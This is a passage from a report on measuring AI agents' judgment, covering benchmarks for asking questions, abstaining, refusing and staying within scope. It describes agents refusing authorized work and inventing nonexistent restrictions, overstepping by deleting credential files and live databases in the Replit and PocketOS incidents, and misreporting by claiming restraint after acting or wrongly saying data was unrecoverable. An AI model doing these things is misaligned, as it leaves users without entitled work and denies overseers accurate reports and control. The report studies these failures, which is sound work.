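Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, even on the film decisions, which were not in its training data.

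Without the hint, the trained model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did correct arithmetic with it. Its decisions were still right about 84% of the time overall, because the exact accuracy hardly matters when the penalties are extreme. But when errors were penalized four times as heavily as escalations, its decisions were right only 48% to 68% of the time.

So the training taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. A refund agent will rarely receive a probability, though a company could calculate one from its past refunds. If 30% of past refunds with conflicting delivery records were wrong, the harness could give the agent that figure whenever delivery records conflict.

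### Planting gaps in a task

The models in *Act or Escalate?* had a prompt in front of them asking whether to escalate. An agent at work has to notice for itself that there is something to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, present a test of this ability, which they built at the data company Scale AI. It works as follows:

1. The researchers start from 150 programming tasks and 150 database questions that leading models can usually solve.
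2. Trained annotators plant three to five gaps in each task, 1,131 in all. About 42% are missing information, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that doesn't define quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.
3. The researchers check that the gaps matter. Without help, the models they use for checking may pass a task at most 5% of the time. With all the answers supplied, at least one model must pass close to 90% of the time.
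4. The agent works on the task with its usual tools and one extra tool, which sends a question to a person. Another AI model plays the person. It gives the missing answer if the question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".
5. The researchers score both the finished work and the questions.

Most gaps become visible only once the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description and the tool for asking questions. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most of what it needs to know.

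The simulated person is stricter than a real colleague. It rejects broad questions, and when a message covers three gaps, it answers only one, although a busy employee might well prefer one message to three. It also treats a sensible question as irrelevant if it concerns something the annotators did not plan.

### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with a measure called Ask-F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a gap. Recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

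Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or about 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, so an agent can't earn a good score by asking about everything.

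Ask-F1 does not account for the costs of errors and questions. An agent that asks four questions and resolves four of five gaps scores 89%, while one that asks ten questions and resolves all five scores 67%. If each question costs $10 and each unresolved gap leads to a $200 error, the first agent costs $240 and the second $100. A deployer with expensive errors should therefore look at recall and precision separately and weigh them using its own costs for errors and questions.

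### How agents did when they had to ask

The table gives the original results. The pass rates count a task as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model and work | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Databases** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
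| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Programming** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

These models had the skill to do most of the tasks, but they failed nearly all the programming tasks once they had to find out what was missing. The pass rates make the failure look worse than it was, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of noticing each gap would find all four gaps in a typical task only 41% of the time.

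The two GPT models missed most gaps and went ahead on false assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 based a query on a database column that it had been told in its instructions did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, sometimes had clear evidence of a problem and still didn't ask. Trinh and colleagues classified 20 of its failures on database tasks as pursuing the wrong goal or making something up. In eight of them, it had a tool for asking but submitted an answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong.

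### Teaching an agent to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it earned a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, finding each gap therefore added 0.55 points, so a question raised the expected score if it had more than about a 15% chance of finding one. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could raise the penalty.

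According to Scale AI, training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and pass rates also rose. Models trained on only one of the two kinds of task also asked better questions on the other.

This is good evidence that developers can teach part of what this report calls judgment. Trinh and colleagues go further and conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because it used only 30 test tasks in each field and every task contained at least three gaps. The model could have improved partly by learning to expect gaps. Testing it on tasks with no gaps, where it should ask no questions, would show how much of the gain came from that.

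### Scores in late 2026

Newer models score much higher. Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranks Meta's Muse Wonder first with 80%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 77%, GPT-6 Astra with 65% and Gemini 4 Argon with 62%, each plus or minus about five points. These figures appear to be pass rates, because the scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex nearly match their combined pass rates in the paper. However, Claude Opus 4.6 has 38% in the ranking and 24% in the paper, so part of the apparent progress may come from a change in how Scale runs the test.

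A pass rate doesn't measure how many needless questions an agent asked. Muse Wonder could have reached 80% with four questions per task or 20, and a deployer who pays the employees who answer them would want to know which.

The ranking also bears on the skeptic's prediction that judgment will simply follow skill. Both have clearly risen from the older models to the newer ones, but they match less closely among current models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), an article from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists GPT-6 Astra at about 57 points on a general index of ability and Meta's low-cost Muse Ember at 36. Yet Muse Ember passed 74% of the HiL-Bench tasks, nine percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra, even though passing takes skill as well as good questions.

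One pair of models is too little evidence to settle the question. Meta may have trained its models to ask for help, which would support treating judgment as something to train separately. But 200 of the 300 tasks are public, and if a developer trains on the test, a high score is much weaker evidence of how the model will do on other work.

### Guessing at facts

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. It asks questions in fields such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not fully correct, including partial answers and admissions of ignorance.

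By this measure, GPT-6.2 Astra guesses 59% of the time at its highest effort setting, and Gemini 4 Argon 4% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Dividing that by the 21% it didn't get right gives a guessing rate of roughly 57%.

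The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 of the other 100 has a rate of 59%. A model that answers 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 60 of the other 600 has a rate of 10%, even though it gives one more wrong answer.

The net score has a built-in escalation threshold of 50%. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and admitting ignorance adds nothing, so a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. A refund company with a 95% threshold needs an agent that is far less willing to guess.

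Developers can change the guessing rate quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the 59% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that OpenAI's models have since become more prone to guessing.

An agent that avoids guessing at facts may still be bad at asking for help. A model answering a factual question can stop at "I don't know", but an agent might look the answer up, and if that fails, it has to ask the right person and use the reply. Often the agent also needs a decision that only its user can make, such as which of two records the company wants to rely on. Gemini 4 Argon guesses far less than Claude Fable 5.2 but passed fewer HiL-Bench tasks, 62% against 77%. The two tests ran the models at different effort settings,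 and Fable's greater skill may explain some of the gap. Even so, a deployer who chose between them by guessing rate would have picked the agent that did worse at working with a person.

### When to ask during a task

HiL-Bench does not score when an agent asks for help, so a question about a gap counts the same whether the agent asks it immediately or after an hour of wasted work.

Shaikh treats timing as a separate problem and calls his method Bayesian self-escalation. The model doing the task estimates its chance of success and updates the estimate at every step, using signs such as how uncertain it is about the next word. A developer first has to learn from past tasks how well those signs predict success, because a model can be confident and wrong. When the estimate falls below a threshold, the model hands the task over.

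A model that hands over a task early avoids wasted work, but waiting gives it more evidence about whether it needs help. In a simulation, Shaikh compared a rule that ignored the value of waiting with one that accounted for it. The first rule handed over 68% of the tasks, most of them at the first step, and 93.4% of the final answers were correct. The second handed over 40%, got 96.0% correct and cost less.

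He then tried a simpler version with a fixed threshold on his two programming models. The small model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Reaching about 75% accuracy took 30% less computation than letting the small model finish every answer and then choosing which ones to pass on. He tested only one pair of small models on one set of tasks, and the stronger model was always available. A human helper may be in a meeting for two hours, which gives an agent reason to ask before it needs the answer or to work on something else while it waits.

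Shaikh also proves a limit on the losses from bad estimates. If the agent uses the right threshold, its extra loss per case is at most the loss from a mistake times the average error in its estimate of *p*. A refund agent whose estimates are off by three percentage points on average loses at most an extra $6 per request. Shaikh concludes that developers should improve the estimates before refining the rule for using them, which is consistent with the result when DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint.

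### What a deployer can log

A deployer can collect evidence of the same kind from an agent's real work. Four things are worth recording.

| What to log | How to find it | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Review a sample of cases in which the agent acted alone | It paid although the delivery records conflicted |
| Needless escalations | Have the agent record what it would have done, and check how often that was right | It asks about lost parcels even when both records agree |
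| Timing | Note what the agent had already done when it asked | It asks which record to trust after sending the money |
| Quality of the question | Note how long the answer took and whether the employee had to ask for more details | It writes "What should I do?" without mentioning the conflict |

Missed escalations are the hardest to find, because nobody receives a message about them. Agent B from the first example settled 910 refunds alone and got ten wrong, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one error. The company can find more errors by also checking every refund a customer disputes and sampling large refunds more heavily.

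Reviewers should judge each case by what the agent could have known at the time. If the threshold for acting is 95% and the agent had a 98% chance of being right, it was correct to act even if it turned out to be wrong. If the agent guessed between two conflicting records, it should have asked, even if the customer got the correct refund.

Needless escalations are easy to overcount. Suppose the refund agent escalates a group of cases in which it has a 90% chance of being right. Each escalation is worthwhile, since acting without asking would cost $20 on average and asking costs $10. But the employee will approve the agent's proposal in nine cases out of ten, and may come to think the agent is wasting their time. The company should instead group similar escalations and work out how often the agent's proposals in each group were wrong. If fewer than 5% were wrong, the agent can stop asking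 about those cases.

An agent should ask more questions if its questions are easier to answer. If the agent names the two conflicting records and proposes an answer, replying might take only $2 of the employee's time instead of $10. The threshold then rises from 95% to 99%, so the agent should escalate more cases.

### Why the escalation rate says little

The easiest measures to log are the share of cases an agent escalates and the number of questions it asks. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 asked an average of 4.7 questions per programming task and 4.5 per database task, but it resolved 35% of the gaps in one kind of task and 61% in the other.

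A falling escalation rate can even be a bad sign. In another of his simulations, Shaikh made 30% of the tasks that the model was going to fail look like tasks it would get right. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A manager who saw only the escalation rate might have concluded that the agent was learning to work independently.

The rate also depends on things other than the agent's judgment. A week of lost parcels will raise it, and a setting like Claude Code's auto mode, which discourages clarifying questions, will lower it. The models in *Act or Escalate?* escalated dilemmas about whom a car should save between 68% and 100% of the time, which seems reasonable when there is no agreed answer.

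The company still needs the number to decide how many employees must be available to answer questions. A sudden change in the number is also a good reason to look at the cases behind it.

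## Measuring whether an agent refuses and stops when it should

An agent that asks a good question can usually finish the job once it has the answer. Some jobs it should not finish, because the request contradicts itself, a necessary tool has failed, or finishing would do harm. It should then withhold the action and say so, by refusing or by asking for clarification. Researchers call this abstention. Four questions help to judge how well an agent did it:

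1. Was it right to refuse?
2. Did the agent refuse before taking a step that nobody could undo?
3. Did it say clearly what it had not done?
4. Did it leave the user a reason, an alternative or a person to turn to?

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel agent that a user asks to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. The agent cancels the flight, finds no suitable seat, and reports that the rebooking failed. It was right not to book an unsuitable seat, and its report was honest. But it fails the second question, because the user no longer has a flight. It also does poorly on the fourth, because the best alternative, keeping the old booking, is no longer available.

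If the agent had looked for a seat first, it could have sent almost the same message and the user could still have traveled. A reviewer therefore needs to see the agent's actions as well as its message.

### Pairs of nearly identical tasks

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Illinois, built 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. An agent should do one task in each pair and decline the other. The two tasks differ in only one way, which may be the wording of the request, the data the agent finds, or the tools it has.

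Each pair has one task the agent should do and one it should refuse, and the agent scores only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that tosses a coin for each task scores 25% on average. In HiL-Bench, by contrast, every task has gaps.

In 131 of the pairs, the user wants the agent to change something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. A program checks the log to see whether the agent used the tools that make the change. GPT-5.4 reads the agent's final message, without the log, and judges whether the agent declined. The agent passes only if both checks give the right result. In the other 132 pairs, the user wants only information, so the score depends only on GPT-5.4's judgment of the message.

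The judge is reliable enough for this purpose, since it agreed with the majority of human annotators on 97% of 277 responses. But on the task it should do, an agent can pass the log check by using the right tools and reporting that it acted, even if it did the work badly.

Other research supports checking the log. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares refusals in text with behavior when tools are available, using 2,304 prompts and 20 forbidden actions, and finds that refusing in text does not reliably carry over to tool calls. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that models that handle images as well as text failed to refuse harmful requests 5.7 percentage points more often, on average, when they could use tools. Even Claude Opus 4.6, the best at refusing without tools, failed to refuse 13.6% of harmful requests without them and 18.1% with them. Testing a model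 only in chat therefore gives a deployer weak evidence about how an agent built on it will behave.

A log can also show whether an agent refrained from an action or tried it and failed. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, three models tried to transfer $5 million from a personal checking account. The transfers failed only because the account held less than $5,000.

### How 17 models did

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 effectively tied for the best paired score, at 59.5% and 59.4%. On average, the 17 models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline. Each model had one attempt per task, and the margin of error on a paired score is about 5.5 points. Liu and colleagues didn't test any of the models that lead in December 2026, so today's best score may well be higher.

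The table averages the models' paired scores for each reason to stop.

| Reason to stop | Example | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | The agent must convert a file but can't write the new format | 67% |
| Failed tool | A required identity check keeps returning errors | 56% |
| Newly discovered risk | A file turns out to be confidential and under embargo | 55% |
| Missing detail | The user wants to send a patient's record but doesn't name the patient | 51% |
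| Ambiguous request | "Clean up" an inbox could mean archive or delete | 39% |
| High stakes | The user asks for the permanent deletion of every document | 36% |
| Contradictory request | The user wants the same cabin class and also a different one | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | One record dates a document to 2024, another to 2025 | 28% |

The models in the benchmark did best when they lacked a tool and worst when two sources disagreed. The refund agent faces such a disagreement, because one record lists the parcel as lost and another lists it as delivered.

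The right response to some of these tasks depends on the deployer. A company that has already approved a mass deletion would want the agent to carry it out, but Liu and colleagues expect the agent to stop and ask for confirmation. They acknowledge that their rules are a sensible default and that real companies have their own.

### Claiming restraint after acting

The log and the message together give four possible outcomes when an agent should decline.

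| | The message declines | The message does not decline |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent withheld the action** | Correct abstention: 59.9% | Silent stop: 17.8% |
| **The agent acted anyway** | Restraint claimed after acting: 2.6% | No abstention: 19.7% |

A silent stop does no direct damage but fails the third question. The refund customer would wait for money that never came, and no employee would know to help. Kimi K2.5 stopped silently in 37.6% of its runs. A deployer who tracks only harmful actions would count these runs as successes. If Liu and colleagues had done the same, the model's paired score would have risen from about 34% to 58%.

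Agents rarely act and then claim to have held back, but this is more dangerous because the user may believe that nothing has happened. In tasks that involved a change and that the agent should have declined, GPT-5.1 did this about 10% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 9%. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Reviewers who read only an agent's messages could count such cases as good judgment in its track record.

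### Seeing the warning and going ahead

For three of the eight reasons to stop (a failed tool, conflicting evidence and a newly discovered risk), the warning sign appears only in the result of a tool call. Liu and colleagues examined 1,637 such runs to see when the warning appeared and what the agent did next. In 74% of the failures, the agent received the warning and went ahead anyway. In 23% it never got far enough to see the warning, and in 3% it acted too early. These figures exclude the flight case because its contradiction was visible in the request.

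A model can have a warning in front of it without recognizing it, so Liu and colleagues go too far in concluding that agents mostly fail to comply with warnings rather than fail to notice them. In one task, location records put a pedestrian in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, and none of the models they examined questioned this. In another task, though, GPT-5.4 stated that a file was confidential and under embargo, then analyzed it anyway.

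The 74% includes both kinds of failure, which need different remedies. The harness can block the use of any file marked confidential, whatever the model decides, but it can block an impossible journey only if someone thought to write a check for it.

### Does skill predict restraint?

Liu and colleagues also claim that an agent's ability to abstain is largely independent of its ability to solve tasks. If so, skeptics are wrong to expect judgment to improve along with skill.

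Part of the evidence is a correlation, calculated within each model, between passing a task it should do and passing the matching task it should decline. A correlation of +1 would mean the two always went together, and 0 that there was no relationship. The average was about −0.10, and no model had a clearly positive result. A deployer therefore can't infer from an agent's success on ordinary refunds that it will stop when the records conflict.

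But this correlation does not show whether more skilled models are better at abstaining than less skilled ones. Suppose one model passes 90% of both kinds of task and another passes 50% of both, with the failures scattered at random. The correlation within each model would be zero, yet the first would be much better at acting and at abstaining.

Across the 17 models, the correlation between average acting and abstaining scores is about −0.3, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.2. The acting score is also a poor measure of skill, because a model can raise it by being more willing to act, which lowers its abstaining score.

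Liu and colleagues deal with this problem by borrowing two measures from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of tasks a model declines when it should, and *F* the share it declines when it should act. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

discrimination = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias toward acting = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

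Claude Opus 4.7 declined about 80% of the tasks it should have declined and 19% of those it should have done. GPT-5.5 declined about 66% and 9%. The two models tell the two kinds of task apart about equally well, with discrimination scores of 1.73 and 1.78. But their biases are 0.01 and 0.47, which means it takes a stronger reason to make GPT-5.5 stop.

The skeptic has a better case on discrimination than the paper's headline suggests. The three highest scores belong to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the flagship models Liu and colleagues tested from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-4o, an old model, scored lowest. The next table shows how the scores changed within four model families.

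| First and last model | Acting | Abstaining | Discrimination | Bias toward acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 81% to 77% | 66% to 79% | 1.46 to 1.73 | 0.29 to 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Flash to 3.1 Pro | 92% to 91% | 44% to 65% | 1.49 to 2.06 | 0.85 to 0.56 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 75% to 87% | 70% to 61% | 1.39 to 1.78 | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro | 82% to 87% | 52% to 43% | 1.27 to 1.32 | 0.49 to 0.76 |

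Claude and Gemini got better at abstaining, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek got worse. Liu and colleagues treat these as changes between generations, but Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash are their companies' smaller, cheaper models, so model size may explain part of the gains. GPT-5.5 abstained less often than GPT-5, even though it was better at identifying when it should abstain. DeepSeek mostly became more likely to act.

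Newer Claude models do not always show more restraint. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a test with unanswerable questions and a search tool that can refuse to return results. The refusals raised the average abstention rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models from 24% to 84%. For the newer Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%.

Greater skill probably helps a model recognize when to stop, but it doesn't determine how readily the model acts. A deployer can change that readiness with a few sentences of instructions. When Liu and colleagues added strict instructions to check each request and refuse if anything was wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's paired score rose from 40% to 63%. The same instructions lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score from 59% to 51%, because it declined 41% of the tasks it should have done.

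### Refusing legitimate work

Over-refusal is when an agent declines a task it should have done. Researchers first measured it in chatbots. According to *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), the 2024 benchmark XSTest traced this to harmless prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, found the same effect with 80,000 prompts and 32 models.

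An agent can look up who authorized an action and what the action would affect, so it doesn't have to rely only on the wording of a request. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents use this information. It contains 1,000 sets of four tasks, and the tasks in each set share the same tools and workflow. One task is ordinary, one looks risky but is authorized, one looks routine but is forbidden, and one is openly harmful.

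| Model | Completed risky-looking authorized tasks | Avoided unsafe actions in routine-looking forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

An agent can fail an authorized task because it lacks skill, so the first column doesn't measure over-refusal alone. Results from two versions of Qwen suggest that refusal explains many of these failures. The uncensored version completed 90% of the authorized tasks, compared with 37% for the ordinary one, but it was also much worse at avoiding forbidden actions. One agent made both errors in the same set of tasks. It refused to publish something it was authorized to publish, then went along with a routine-looking request that led to the public harassment of a particular person.

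GPT-5.5 looks overcautious in AgentBoundary, although it leaned toward acting in AgentAbstain. These results are compatible because most of AgentAbstain's tasks involve something missing, broken or contradictory, while AgentBoundary's involve apparent misuse. A model can be too quick to act on a guess about what a user meant and also too quick to refuse a request that looks like misuse. A deployer who tried to fix the guessing with a general instruction to be more careful could make the unnecessary refusals worse.

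Over-refusal is also uncommon in some kinds of work. *SkillShield* (2026) reports that six models, tested on 731 ordinary programming tasks with five existing sets of security defenses, refused no tasks on safety grounds. The test covered only the models' first responses, but it suggests that a company can't apply AgentBoundary's rates to routine programming.

Yang and colleagues reduced over-refusal by adding a small model that revises an agent's reasoning just before the agent acts. On average across ten setups, agents completed 18 percentage points more of the authorized tasks that looked risky, and avoided unsafe actions 5 points more often in the forbidden tasks that looked routine. GPT-5.5 completed 58% of the authorized tasks instead of 29%, but its safety score across all four kinds of task fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

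One model can do better than another on both unsafe action and over-refusal. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measured both in 13 models during long tasks with simulated users, some of them manipulative. Runs that broken tools had made inconclusive were set aside so that technical failures wouldn't be counted as refusals. In the preliminary results, models that took more unsafe actions also tended to refuse more legitimate work. GPT-5.6 Sol had an unsafe action rate of 2% and an over-refusal rate of 7%, compared with 58% and 33% for Mistral Large 3.

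This supports the skeptic's prediction across models going back to GPT-3.5 Turbo. It helps less in choosing between models that are already good at avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna took unsafe actions at similar rates (4% and 5%), but Opus refused legitimate work nearly twice as often (17% versus 9%).

### Partial help and honest reasons

An agent often has better options than complying fully or refusing outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to help as far as it safely could. The training penalized unsafe answers by severity and rewarded useful answers, including those that redirected the user to something safer. Compared with the earlier model o3, GPT-5 was more helpful, and its remaining safety failures were less severe.

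Partial help can conflict with the third question, though. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) distinguishes five responses: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. It defines partial compliance as giving general information without saying that anything has been held back. In a chat, this may spare the user an awkward refusal, but an agent that refunds one of two parcels and doesn't mention the other leaves the customer with a false idea of what happened. The agent should say which parcel it refunded, which it didn't, and who will decide on the remaining refund.

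*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the reasons chatbots gave for refusing harmful requests. About 70% of the refusals appealed to ethics and 23% gave no reason. Neither kind of refusal is much use to an employee who needs to know whether a permission is missing, a record is wrong or a tool has failed.

The reason an agent gives for refusing also has to be true. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models tools that silently returned empty or broken results. With neutral instructions, only one of 396 usable responses blamed a rule or restriction that did not exist. After Singh added ordinary language about protecting privacy and data to the instructions, 15 of 380 did, or about 4%. For example, a model would say it couldn't open a medical record for privacy reasons when the tool had returned nothing. An employee who believed this would look for a missing permission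 instead of repairing the tool, and a reviewer might count the response as a good refusal.

### If only refusals count

Suppose the refund company receives 1,000 requests and should decline 50 of them. Agent C declines all 1,000. Agent D declines 45 of the 50 bad requests and 10 of the 950 good ones. If the company counts only declined bad requests, C scores 100% and D scores 90%, so C would get the wider permission.

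Suppose paying a bad request costs $200 and refusing a good one costs $30 in complaints and extra work. C's 950 wrong refusals would cost $28,500. D's 5 wrong payments and 10 wrong refusals would cost $1,300.

A deployer who looks only at unsafe actions can easily promote an agent that leaves too much authorized work undone. In AgentBoundary, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 both avoided unsafe actions in 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but Kimi K3 completed twice as many of the authorized tasks that looked risky.

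Using past refusals as examples of good conduct carries a similar risk. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) showed models a series of refusals and then gave them ordinary tasks. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused about 15% of the ordinary tasks, up from none. Most of the other models also became more likely to refuse, though one Qwen model stayed below 1%.

The refund company can avoid rewarding needless refusals by building pairs of test cases from past requests. It could take a request that an employee approved, change one of the two delivery records so that they conflict, and give the agent both versions in a test system. The agent should pay the original request and escalate the altered one before sending any money.

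## Measuring whether an agent stays within what it was asked to do

An agent could handle both versions of that request correctly and still do something nobody asked for. Suppose the company lets the refund agent edit order records so that it can correct addresses. An employee approves a refund for a lost parcel, but the refund form rejects it because the order record lists the parcel as delivered. The agent changes the record to "lost", and the refund goes through. The agent would pass a test of skill because it completed the task, and a test of abstention because it was right to pay. But nobody authorized it to change the delivery record, which the company may need when it claims the money back from the courier.

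*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the user's request didn't authorize, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads something sensitive, such as a file of passwords. Considering such an action without taking it doesn't count.

The main example is a folder with five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth, named ".env.old", holds the only copy of the credentials for a live database. The user casually asks the agent to tidy up. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three of the four coding agents tested deleted the credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files, which the usual measure counts as a success because the junk was removed.

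The agent could have opened the file and checked its contents, and asking the user would have taken a few seconds. In the agent's defense, the file's name does make it look disposable.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to the AI Incident Database's *Replit* entry, the agent had repeatedly been told not to make changes. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

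The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry describes a similar loss on April 24, 2026. A coding agent from Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was supposed to work in a staging environment, a separate copy used for testing. Futurism reports that the agent had run into a credential problem, but cautions that the founder's account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation of what went wrong.

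The hosting company, Railway, published its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the data, though nobody had told it to delete a database. The token gave access to the customer's whole account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent used an API that carried them out immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to the API. Abdelwahab doesn't name the customer, but Tom's Hardware links the post to PocketOS.

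A token with narrower permissions would have stopped one agent, and keeping the live database separate would have stopped the other, so both cases are also failures of least privilege. They are poor evidence of how often agents overstep, because minor incidents, such as an agent deleting a few unimportant files, don't make the news.

### Setting traps for an agent

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Bench to measure the rate on ordinary requests, with no attacker involved. It works as follows:

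1. Each of the 500 scenarios has a request, a set of files, a test of whether the agent finished the task, and one or more traps, which are specific actions outside the request.
2. The researchers run three scripted behaviors, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. They keep a scenario only if the agent can finish without triggering a trap and the overeager script triggers more traps than the cautious one.
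3. During a real run, they log the agent's commands and its use of built-in file tools, and compare the files before and after.
4. Fixed rules decide whether the agent finished and, separately, whether it triggered a trap.

The study covered about 7,500 tests on 15 combinations of four harnesses and six models. The harnesses' approval prompts were switched off, so the results describe what an agent does when nothing stops it. A Claude Code user with permission settings on would see fewer oversteps reach their files.

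### Spelling out the limits

The researchers first wrote 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one prompt contained a block stating what the user consented to. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, the agent never overstepped when the prompt included the block, but it overstepped in 13 of the 76 scenarios (17.1%) without it. Removing the block raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6.

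Qu and colleagues conclude that a prompt that lists the limits does not test whether an agent can infer them. A company that tests its agent with a page of detailed limits, then lets employees give it one-line requests, has therefore not measured whether the agent can infer the limits those requests leave out.

Stating an agent's limits does not reliably keep it within them. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also varied the wording, the files and the traps, GLM-4.6 overstepped 14.4% of the time with no stated limits and 11.8% with explicit ones. That difference of 2.6 percentage points could easily be chance. The 76 earlier scenarios were picked by hand, so the jump to 17.1% is closer to the maximum effect of stated limits than to their average effect. In one scenario with explicit limits, GLM-4.6 deleted an entire folder, including a file marked "do not delete". A deployer who can't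 risk such a deletion needs a rule in the harness to prevent it.

### One model in four harnesses

The table shows how often three models overstepped in each harness.

| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks finished, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
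| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

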